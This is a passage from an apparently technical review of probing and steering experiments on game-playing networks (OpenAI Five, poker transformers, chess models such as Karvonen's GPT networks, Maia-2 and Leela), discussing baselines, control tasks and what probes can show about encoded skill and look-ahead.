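OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, used a far larger network than the landmark agents did. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's buildings, and each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that each hero had its own copy of one network, whose memory was a list of 4,096 numbers carried from step to step. The network learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

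In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small non-linear networks, which they called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from this memory. Some decoders predicted the team's objectives, such as whether a hero would help destroy an enemy building, and others predicted the enemy's objectives, meaning whether the enemy would destroy one of the team's buildings.

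The decoders had to learn that an event was coming and roughly how soon. Their target was 1 just before a building fell and shrank going backwards in time, with a horizon of two minutes. One minute before the event it was about 0.61, and two minutes before about 0.37. Training data arrived in slices of 34 seconds, so a slice often ended before the building fell. In that case, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice took the place of the missing future. Berner and colleagues blocked the training signal of these decoders from reaching the agent, so the decoders did not put the information there themselves. (The decoder for the chance of winning was an exception. It had a very small influence on the agent's training.)

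Raiman and colleagues chose a threshold for each prediction on 4,000 games and tested on another 1,000 games of self-play. They plotted F1 and recall (the share of real events the decoder caught) at different points in the agent's training. Predictions of the team's objectives were best after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives were still improving at the end, after 56,000. They reported a warning time of 30 to 90 seconds. In one of the matches against the champions, the decoders identified the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to take them.

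Warning times are measured from the earliest correct prediction of each event, so a decoder that constantly predicted the event would appear to give very early warnings. The times therefore mean little unless the rate of false alarms is low. Raiman and colleagues also reported no comparison with predictions made directly from the agent's input, which contained about 16,000 values, including the health of every visible building and the position of every visible hero. The decoder's predictions improved as the agent trained, which is some evidence that they depend on what the network learned, because early versions of the agent roughly approximate an untrained network. But later versions also play more purposefully, so they may have been easier to predict if each version was scored on its own games.

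There is some evidence that the decoders tracked the plans of the agent's own team. Berner and colleagues describe two heroes who began attacking a tower in the first game of the final. The predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose, then dropped to zero when human opponents chased them off. Half a minute later the team's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower anyway, so the decoder had tracked what the heroes would do and not simply what would happen to the tower.

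A forecast of the enemy's actions is weaker evidence of a represented intention. If a tower is badly damaged and undefended, and several enemy heroes were last seen nearby, it will probably fall whatever anyone intends. The label also misses attacks that the enemy planned and then abandoned. Training encouraged this sort of forecast too, because part of the network estimated future reward, and the reward went down when the enemy earned points, for example by destroying a tower. The memory therefore had to contain some information that predicted such losses, whether or not it contained anything about the enemy's plans.

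Attacks that the enemy plans but then abandons could help distinguish a representation of the enemy's intention from a prediction of what it will do. In self-play the enemy is a copy of the same network, so a researcher could run the team-objective decoders on the enemy's memory and use their output as a record of its current plan. The researcher could then train a second probe to predict that plan from the agent's memory alone. If this probe succeeded even when the enemy later turned back, and did better than a probe given the visible positions, that would be much stronger evidence that the agent represents the enemy's intention. Neither Raiman and colleagues nor Berner and colleagues describe a test like this.

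### What the poker probes measured

To look for the beliefs about hidden information that their argument predicts, Kamel and colleagues trained a network with the design of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. In this form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five more on the table. The simulated players estimated their chances of winning, then acted according to a style, including a bluffing rate, that the program drew at random for each hand.

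Kamel and colleagues trained probes to predict hand rank and equity. Hand rank is the category of a player's best combination, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe identified it with about 80% accuracy and a non-linear one with about 98%. Equity is the player's chance of winning the pot. For the equity test, they hid everyone's private cards except player one's. A non-linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with equity estimates from simulation, which means they accounted for about 35% of the variation in those estimates. Both quantities were easiest to recover from the earliest layers.

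Kamel and colleagues take these results as evidence that the network has developed its own representation of the game. But because the results come from non-linear probes on early layers, the network may only encode the cards, with the probe computing their value.

A tiny example shows why. Take two cards, each either a King or a Queen, and let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a King and 0 for a Queen. The probe has to say whether they form a pair. A linear probe computes a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c, which gives these scores:

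- two Kings: a + b + c
- two Queens: c
- King then Queen: a + c
- Queen then King: b + c

The scores of the two pairs add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the scores of the two mixed hands. It is therefore impossible for both pairs to score above a threshold and both mixed hands below it, whatever a, b and c are. A non-linear probe with two hidden units can compute

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂),

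which is 1 for either pair and 0 otherwise. This probe detects pairs perfectly, but its input contains only the two cards. The network feeding it has worked out nothing.

The early layers of the poker network probably hold the cards in nearly their original form. A probe with a hidden layer could compute hand rank from those cards itself, which would explain why accuracy rises from 80% with a linear probe to 98%. The linear probe's 80% is harder to dismiss, but interpreting it requires knowing how well a linear probe does on the cards themselves, or on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. Kamel and colleagues report neither. They attribute the drop in accuracy in later layers to the network discarding what it doesn't need to predict the next token. This may be right, but accuracy would also drop if the network never computed hand rank and its later layers kept less information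 about the cards.

When a network does compute a variable, the probe's score often starts low and rises with depth. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) probed a small language model for a judgement of validity. The probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 in the first few layers and about 0.95 by layer 16, compared with 0.76 for a baseline using only the words. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for goals, a result closer to finding an intention than anything in the poker experiment. It trained a six-layer transformer on recordings of an agent moving through a grid world. The recordings did not include the agent's current subgoal, but linear probes could recover it deep in the network.

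The poker probes also weren't trained to predict opponents' cards or intentions. Hand rank depends on a player's own cards and the shared ones. Equity depends partly on the other players, but before the shared cards appear, a pair of aces has a good chance of winning whether or not an opponent plans to bluff. A probe could therefore predict much of a player's equity from that player's cards, without any information about opponents.

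Another test comes closer to predicting behaviour. Kamel and colleagues hid the token for an action, such as a fold or a call, and used probes to identify the missing action. Both kinds of probe reached about 80% accuracy. However, the network was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so identifying the action this way is close to reading the network's own output.

The same simulator could supply better labels. It deals the opponents' cards and sets how often each player bluffs, so a probe could try to predict either from the betting. Bluffing rates would be hard to recover because the simulator draws new styles for every hand, so the network has only a few actions to learn from. Opponents' cards are more promising, and Sobotka and colleagues probed language models for them in an enlarged version of Kuhn poker. Even so, the network may represent the cards only weakly. *SkyNet* (2026) trained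 a card-playing network with extra objectives to encourage beliefs about hidden information, and a linear probe on that network explained at most 17% of the variation in the total of the opponent's hidden cards.

### A checklist for probe results

An untrained copy of the network, with the same design and random weights, shows how much the probe can extract without any learning by the network. Karvonen used one when probing for player skill in chess. Probes on an untrained network can score well above chance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained linear probes to separate pairs of categories in a language model. On the untrained model, their median accuracy was 65% on the residual stream, compared with 50% for shuffled labels, and 80% on units inside the layers. On the trained model's residual stream, accuracy was above 99%, so the network's learning accounted for most of the result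 in this case.

A baseline fitted to the raw input, in this case the game record, sets the minimum score a probe should beat. It should include a non-linear model, for the reasons given in the landmark and poker-hand examples. Garg applied this check to published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a language model. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier that counted short strings of text in the conversation reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these facts, so the probes' high scores couldn't show whether the model had inferred anything about the user. The same problem could arise in a game where players announce their plans in chat.

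*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to test the probe itself. For probes that identify parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be category 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Training would not lead a language model to represent these random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a non-linear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between a probe's two scores is called its selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the non-linear one, even though they scored almost the same on the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to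 judge probes.

For a poker probe, the equivalent would be to assign a random hand rank to every combination of cards. In games where a probe covers many time steps, it can sometimes predict the label from the step number alone, just as it can from the position in a chain of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this with two controls. One gives all examples at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. The second would suit games well because it shows whether a probe can distinguish partners with different goals at the same time step.

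The raw-input baseline is still needed when a probe has been tested on a control task. Control tasks measure how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, but detecting a pair of Kings or Queens takes only two hidden units and no memorising. A small non-linear probe could therefore fail the control task and pass the real one by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

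When fitting the probe, the researcher should hold out whole opponents as well as whole games. Otherwise the probe may only have learned to recognise a few familiar players. If the held-out opponents were also absent from the network's training, testing on them also shows whether the network's estimate of intentions extends to new players.

Finally, the labels should be balanced, or the score should correct for their imbalance. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each label, so with three landmarks, always guessing "landmark 3" scores 33% however often landmark 3 is the right answer. An agent's own play can also narrow the range of situations it meets, as it did when agents favoured particular landmarks. *When Does Reward Teach State?* therefore adds a probe trained on random play.

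| Check | What it guards against | Landmarks, 2018 | OpenAI Five, 2019 | Poker, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Crediting training with what random weights already provide | Not reported | Only earlier versions of the agent | Not reported |
| Raw-input baseline | A label that the input gives away | Linear only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Control task | A probe that memorises | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
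| Unseen opponents | Recognition of familiar players | For the agents' play, not for the probe | Matches against the human champions, without overall scores | Not relevant to a player's own cards |
| Balanced labels | High scores from guessing the commonest answer | Yes, by shuffling agents in training | F1 and recall in place of accuracy | Yes for hand rank, by limiting common hands |

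## Player skill in chess networks, and whether the network uses it

The probes for landmarks, Dota 2 attacks and poker hands did not show whether the networks used the information the probes recovered. The first clear evidence that a network uses such information came from chess, though it concerns a player's skill rather than their intentions.

### How chess ratings work

A chess rating estimates a player's strength from past results. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings gives the score that each player should expect. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), which rated chess-playing language models by matching them against the chess engine Stockfish, writes the rule as

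E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400)),

where E is the expected score per game, with 1 for a win and 1/2 for a draw. A player rated 1700 should score 76% against one rated 1500. With a gap of 500 points, the stronger player should score about 95%. After N games with a total score of W, the rating becomes

R_new = R_current + K × (W − N × E),

where K sets how fast ratings change. If K is 16, the 1700 player gains about 4 points for beating the 1500 player and drops about 12 for losing.

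Nearly all the games in the experiments below come from Lichess, a chess website with a public archive. Lichess rates players with Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is and how erratic the player's results are.

A rating summarises many games, so it is a noisy label for any one of them. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) used 1.2 million Lichess games to train a network to estimate both players' ratings from a single game. Its average error was 239 points when it saw only the moves, compared with 346 for always guessing the average rating. Adding clock times reduced the error to 182. In the fastest games, the network did worse than guessing the average when it saw only the moves. The moves of a single game therefore contain some evidence of skill, but not a great deal.

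### A skill estimate inside a move predictor

Karvonen's two chess networks have the GPT design and learned to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. The smaller has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (learned numbers), and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. The records list only moves, not player ratings, so any estimate of a player's skill has to come from the moves.

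Karvonen trained linear probes on activations from turns 25 to 35 (a turn is one move by each side), because earlier positions give little evidence of skill. At first the probe predicted White's rating as a number. Its average error of 150 points is less impressive than it seems, because most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, and always guessing 1725 would miss by no more than 175 points in those games. A probe on an untrained network had an error of 215 points.

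Karvonen therefore used a task whose results were easier to interpret, training the probe to decide whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on an untrained copy. For the smaller network, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%. The gap between the trained and untrained versions of the larger network is good evidence that it learned something about skill. But the test only compared players at least 500 points apart, so it gives little evidence of how well the probe could tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player.

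It is less clear how much the network had to compute to represent player skill. A network with random weights passes on some of the text it receives, and strong and weak players may differ in obvious ways, such as their choice of opening. A classifier that counted short strings of moves, like the one Garg used on conversations, would be a harder baseline to beat than a random network, but Karvonen does not report one.

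The skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board probes peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it selects. But the last layer also holds the network's prediction of the next move, and a prediction of strong moves suggests that the player is strong. The probes might be detecting skill from this prediction rather than from a skill estimate that influenced it.

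### Adding and subtracting skill

Karvonen tested whether the network uses a skill estimate by steering it while it played, with the same formula as for the deleted pawn, x′ = x + αp, where p is now a skill vector and a negative α pushes towards weaker play. The more successful way to compute p was to subtract the average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players. The other way was to subtract the probe's low-skill weights from its high-skill weights. In the larger network, the best setting for improving play added a tenth of the more successful vector at each of five late layers. Large pushes produced illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen kept α small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal.

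The networks played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, which Karvonen estimates at roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

| Network and start | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
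| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The improvements are better evidence than the drops, because many kinds of damage make a network lose more often but few would make it win more. Karvonen reports no trials with random vectors of the same size, so some of the fall from 69.6% to 11.9% could be due to such damage.

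From the normal start, however, the larger network improved by only 2.7 percentage points, or about 23 rating points by the Elo formula. Chance would seldom produce a difference that large over 5,000 games, but Karvonen tried several layers and strengths and reported the best results. This selection cannot explain the rise from 16.7% to 43.2% after random moves, or about 230 rating points.

*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's informal write-up, proposes that random moves hurt the network so much, and a skill vector helps, because the network is still predicting likely moves, as it learned to do. Strong players are unlikely to begin a game with 20 random moves, so a good predictor should forecast weak moves from then on. This is the same inference as in the earlier example of a player who blunders, but from many more blunders. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as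 low-skill, which supports this explanation.

The explanation also fits the small gain from the normal start. Players in the training data have an average rating of 1690, while the network's score of 69.6% against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1440. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but Karvonen suggests that in normal games the network is already imitating players stronger than itself. If so, raising its estimate of their skill can add little.

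The skill vector may contain more than skill, because strong and weak players probably reach different kinds of positions by turn 25, and the difference between their average activations would include this. Adding the vector after random moves might help partly by making the activations look more like those of an ordinary game. A researcher could check this with pairs of move lists that reach the same position, one through sensible moves and the other through obvious detours. If the network estimates skill, it should predict weaker moves after the detours even though the board is identical, and adding the skill vector should remove the difference.

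Random openings cut the larger network's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. Under either explanation, adding the vector raised it to 43.2%, recovering about half of the loss. Adding the same few hundred numbers at every step can't teach a network chess, so the network must already have had most of the ability behind those extra wins.

### Whose skill is it?

Karvonen's probe predicts White's rating, but it is too early to call what it found an opponent model. On Lichess, White's rating is also a good guess at Black's, because evenly matched games vastly outnumber uneven ones. Omori and Tadepalli withheld each player's rating when their network estimated the other's, so that it couldn't just give a similar number. Karvonen's probe could have succeeded by picking up mistakes from either side, and the network it reads might have only one estimate, for the general level of the game.

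The network also has no side of its own, since during training it predicts White's and Black's moves in turn. The skill that matters most for each prediction is that of the player about to move. The network might therefore store the skill of the player to move and the skill of the other player, much as it codes pieces as "mine" and "yours". In the steering results, adding the skill vector makes the network choose much better moves for the side it is playing, so the vector probably doesn't represent only the other player's skill.

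The chess network in *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) takes both players' ratings as inputs, so we can measure how much each one affects its predictions. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million Lichess games and gave extra weight to games between players of different strength. Changing the rating of the player to move altered up to 22% of the predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered up to 6%. People sometimes play differently against stronger or weaker opponents, even though in theory the best move doesn't depend on the opponent, and Tang and colleagues think Maia-2 learned this. The network therefore uses information about the other player, but only because its designers supplied it.

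Another network of this kind, Allie, reads the moves of a game in order, as Karvonen's networks do. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, put two extra vectors in front of the moves, one for each player's rating. The vector for a rating k is a blend of two learned vectors,

e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

A rating of 1500 is thus 60% "weak" and 40% "strong". Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of Allie and the original Maia in 7,483 games against people on Lichess. With its skill level set to match its opponent's, Allie without search was roughly an even match for players below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. Adding a search through possible continuations, which ran longer where a person would think longer, cut the average mismatch in strength from 127 to 49 points. Setting a high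 rating could not make the network play better than it was able to, which is consistent with the small gain Karvonen found from the normal starting position.

Earlier moves can reveal more than skill. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search. Maia-3 receives both players' ratings, but its predictions still improved substantially when the previous seven board positions were added to its input. Some of this gain may come from plans, since a player who has started an attack will often continue it, and some may come from simpler clues, such as which piece has just moved. The improvement shows that earlier positions contain information about players beyond their ratings, but not that Maia-3 represents their intentions.

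Games between players of unequal skill could show whether Karvonen's networks track each player's skill separately. A researcher would collect equal numbers of games in four groups: both players strong, both weak, only White strong, and only Black strong. White's rating would then not predict Black's. The researcher could then fit separate probes for each player, and for positions with White to move and with Black to move, in case the network encodes skill relative to the player whose turn it is. If the network tracks only the overall level of the game, the probes will not reliably identify the stronger player.

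A player who is 500 rating points stronger will usually be winning by turn 25, so a probe could identify the stronger player from who has more pieces. The test should therefore use positions that Stockfish evaluates as roughly equal.

Steering would provide a further check. Suppose the network is choosing White's moves and the researcher adds a vector for Black's skill. If the vector represents the opponent, White's play should change only slightly, as people's play does against stronger opponents, and Maia-2's 6% gives a rough idea of how much. If White plays much better, the vector represents the level of the game or the skill of whoever is moving. Sparse autoencoders might also find separate features for the two players. Karvonen and colleagues checked their chess autoencoders' features only against board properties, not against players' ratings.

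### Weak moves without missing information

After random openings, Karvonen's network played far below its ability. Maia-2 makes it easier to study why this can happen, because researchers can lower its skill setting without changing the board position or the network's weights. If its queen is under attack, for example, Maia-2 might move the queen to safety at a high setting but take a pawn and lose the queen at a low one.

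Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) consider two hypotheses about such cases in *Playing Dumb*. One is that the low setting changes what the network *encodes*, so that the attack on the queen is missing or less distinct in its activations. The other is that it changes how the network *uses* what it encodes, so that the attack is just as easy to decode but has less influence on the move.

To compare them, Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting and switches to the best move at some higher setting, without switching back. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They always gave both players the same rating, so a low setting meant a weak player facing another weak player.

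They then trained linear probes for 172 facts about the board. These included whether a piece on a given square had more attackers than defenders, whether a player could capture the queen, and whether a knight was attacking two valuable pieces at once (a fork). Average accuracy was about 96% at every skill setting, compared with 50% by chance. Probes trained at the highest setting still reached about 93% when tested at the lowest.

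These results count against the encoding hypothesis, but Maia-2's design made them likely. The first part of the network turns the board into features, and the ratings enter only in the two transformer blocks that follow, where they affect how attention combines those features. Since each block only adds to the residual stream, simple facts about the board can easily pass through the network at any rating setting.

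All 172 facts can also be read from the current position without looking ahead. Tang and colleagues had earlier probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, which is harder to determine. Probes applied after the transformer blocks were more accurate at high skill settings than at low ones. The most natural interpretation of the two findings is that a low setting leaves facts such as "the queen is under attack" intact but weakens the network's judgement of who is winning. The encoding hypothesis may therefore be wrong for simple facts and partly right for judgements that draw on many of them.

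### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2 could make better use of what it encodes by retraining only its output layer, the final weighted sum that turns activations into scores for moves. This layer contains about 8% of the network's parameters. They trained it to choose the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting, and they trained a separate output layer for each of 71 facts that had enough suitable positions.

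In another experiment, they changed the activations but not the weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on part of the second transformer block and picked out the features that best tracked each fact. They then multiplied the values of up to 20 of these features by as much as 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move on positions kept out of training.

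| Skill setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The gap in the "unchanged" column is much larger than in ordinary play, because Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the skill setting matters. The lowest band covers two of Maia-2's eleven settings, and by construction the network is always wrong at the lower of the two.

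The random features make almost no difference, so the gain to 42.7% comes from what the relevant features encode rather than from disturbing the network in general. Amplifying the relevant features changed average probe accuracy by less than one percentage point. The facts were about as easy to decode as before, but they had more influence on the move.

The retrained output layer has a larger effect. A small example shows how this is possible. Let t be 1 if the queen is under attack and 0 if it is safe, and let s be 1 at a high skill setting and 0 at a low one. Suppose the original output layer gives these scores:

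- move the queen: t + 1.5s
- take a pawn: 2

When the queen is under attack, moving it scores 2.5 at the high setting and 1 at the low setting, so the network moves the queen only at the high setting. t is 1 at both settings, so a probe for the attack would be right each time. A new output layer that scores "move the queen" as 3t would save the queen at either setting.

A new output layer whose training included activations from the low setting could also learn to correct for that setting. To check for this, Jiao and colleagues trained output layers only on activations from the highest setting. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. They would have failed there if they had relied on something like s, so this is strong evidence that the low-skill activations contain the information needed for the better move in much the same form as the high-skill ones.

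The 82.8% overstates how well Maia-2 could play at a low setting with a new output layer. Jiao and colleagues tested each layer on positions where a particular fact was present and the best move responded to it. For example, they tested a layer trained on attacks against a certain square in positions where responding to such an attack was correct, which is like telling a chess student the theme of a puzzle. On positions chosen for other facts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original in every band except the lowest. They take this as evidence that the recovery is specific to each fact, but it also means they have not shown that one output layer can recover strong play in general.

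### How the skill setting weakens play

Recovering a better move shows that the necessary information was available, but not how Maia-2 normally arrives at the worse move. The original output layer is the same at every skill setting and receives no rating, so Jiao and colleagues point out that the change between settings must begin earlier, in the transformer blocks, and that the retrained layer compensates for it afterwards.

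There is some evidence about the mechanism from Maia-3. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied its attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information from one square of the board to another. The version that Litman used has eight layers with 16 heads each. Litman removed one head at a time and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. The average depth of the heads that mattered was then

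depth = Σ (layer × size of effect) / Σ (size of effect).

For knight moves that attacked the king and queen at once, this depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. One head in an early layer had about the same effect at every rating. The effects of two heads in later layers grew four- to eightfold, and at a rating of 2500 together they accounted for 30% of the total. One of these two heads seems to connect valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them. The depth also increased for blunders and other alternative moves, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, so part of the shift is unrelated to forks.

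At low ratings, an early and fairly general computation still contributes to the choice of a fork, while later, more specialised ones contribute much less. This could fit either hypothesis, since the later heads may no longer detect forks at low ratings, or may detect them with little effect on the move. Removing a head cannot distinguish these cases because the move's score would barely change in either. Probing the heads' outputs for forks at each rating would help.

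Repeating Jiao and colleagues' probes on Maia-3 would also be a fairer test of the encoding hypothesis than probing Maia-2 was. Maia-3 receives the ratings together with the board at the start, so it never processes the board without them.

### When moves understate what a network encodes

At a low skill setting, Maia-2's moves might suggest that it missed an attack on its queen, even though a simple probe could find that attack in its activations. This happens because the network learned to predict the moves of people at each level, and a weak player's most likely move is sometimes a blunder. Karvonen's network plays badly after random moves, apparently for the same reason, except that it has to infer the low skill from the game.

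Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of an AI system's abilities should vary the conditions it works under and try limited interventions like theirs, because its performance in one condition may understate what it can do. They don't claim that a language model asked to act like a beginner works the same way, though language models that play games can also encode more about an opponent than their own moves reflect.

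The same gap limits what any opponent model could learn about Maia-2 from its play. A network that estimated Maia-2's skill from its moves would at best recover the rating the researchers had chosen. The moves alone would give little indication that a different output layer could often find the better move.

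## Looking for the opponent's reply inside a chess engine

Before moving, a chess player usually considers how the opponent will answer. A network that chooses strong moves may do something similar. If so, its activations should contain the expected reply. Karvonen's networks and Maia-2 are poor places to look for that reply because they learned to imitate human moves, including careless ones. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network, is a better place to look because it learned to win.

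In normal play, Leela combines a network that suggests moves with a search that tries out continuations one by one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability. It still plays well on its own. A program using a slightly smaller version of the network, also without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

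The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Leela keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each token. At the end, it scores a move using only the vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store future moves in the vectors for their squares.

They count each side's turn as a separate move. In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. These are the first move, the reply and the follow-up, and the first move makes sense only to someone who has thought of the follow-up.

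### How the patching experiment worked

Many good chess moves can be found without looking ahead, by following a simple rule such as "take the undefended queen". To find positions where such rules fail, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and filtered them with a tiny 390,000-parameter network related to Leela. They kept a puzzle only if the tiny network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less while the full network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply had to be easy to predict, with a probability of at least 50% from the tiny network, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

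Activation patching needs a second position to copy activations from. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a variant only if the full network's probability for the original solution fell below 10% while the tiny network's output hardly changed. They then picked the remaining variant that changed the tiny network's move probabilities least. The two positions therefore look similar to a player who relies on rules of thumb, but the solution works in only one of them.

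They then ran the full network on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. In the earlier poker example, a patch partly restored a behaviour. Here it damages one, so a large drop in the solution's probability means that the square carried information the network needed. They measured the drop in log odds,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

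where p is the probability of the solution. A drop of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%, and a drop of 0.55 takes it from 50% to 37%.

### The player's own next move

In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands because both were bound to matter. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the knight puzzle, the altered square, h6, matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle ones and g6 in the last ones. This is the order one would expect if the network computes the follow-up before it selects the first move.

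One attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information. A head has a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much one square's vector takes from the other's. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the weight that lets the first move's landing square take information from the follow-up move's landing square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

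Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. When the follow-up was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed. They did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles whose line continued past the follow-up, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for a different kind of piece had little effect, so the network seems to use the matching heads to compute what the piece would do after it landed.

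Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square. It gives each square y the score

score_y = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c,

where h_y is the vector for that square, h_first is the vector for the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are fitted to the puzzles. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues do not report a probe on the raw board, but their filter partly makes up for this. The tiny network rarely finds the follow-up even when it is time to play it, so the answer can't be very easy to read off the position.

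### Why patching the reply does so little

The opponent's reply, which matters most for an opponent model, did not stand out in the patching results. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so the reply and the first move land on the same square and patching cannot separate their effects. Jenner and colleagues also checked the other 17%, and the reply's square was not unusually important there.

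They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that log odds may be the wrong measure of its effect. Suppose a move allows two replies, one that leaves you with a 70% chance of winning and one that leaves you with 90%. Against a strong opponent, the move is worth 70%. If you overlook the opponent's better reply, the move seems to be worth 90%, so you have more reason to play it. Overlooking your own best follow-up makes the move seem worse. We would therefore not expect a patch that removed the opponent's best reply to lower the log odds of the solution.

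*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence for choosing between these explanations. Cruz trained probes on puzzles in which five consecutive moves land on five different squares. The probes recovered both the player's and the opponent's moves with high accuracy, so the reply is present in the activations. Part of that accuracy comes from the board itself, because probes on an untrained network also did notably better on the first move and the reply than on later moves.

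The opponent's second reply, the fourth move of the line, is a better test of obviousness, because the filter required only the first reply to be easy and Cruz's probes predicted the fourth move less accurately than the player's fifth. If obviousness explained the missing effect, patching the fourth move's square should have done more damage. Patching it had no significant effect in any group of puzzles where that square was distinct, whereas patching the fifth move's square had an effect in most groups. This favours the log-odds explanation, but only moderately, because replies in chess puzzles are often close to forced even without a filter.

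A third possibility is that Black has to make the same capture in both the original puzzle and the altered one. Patching can only reveal information that differs between the two positions, so it would copy in the same reply and change nothing. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz reports how often this happens.

Testing positions with tempting mistakes could distinguish all three explanations. A researcher would collect positions in which a natural-looking move fails to one particular reply, then alter each position so that the reply no longer works. Patching that reply's square should then raise the log odds of the mistake. If this happened even for easy replies, obviousness could not be hiding the effect, but if it happened only for replies that the tiny network misses, obviousness would be the better explanation. The third explanation would not apply because the reply differs between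 the two positions by design.

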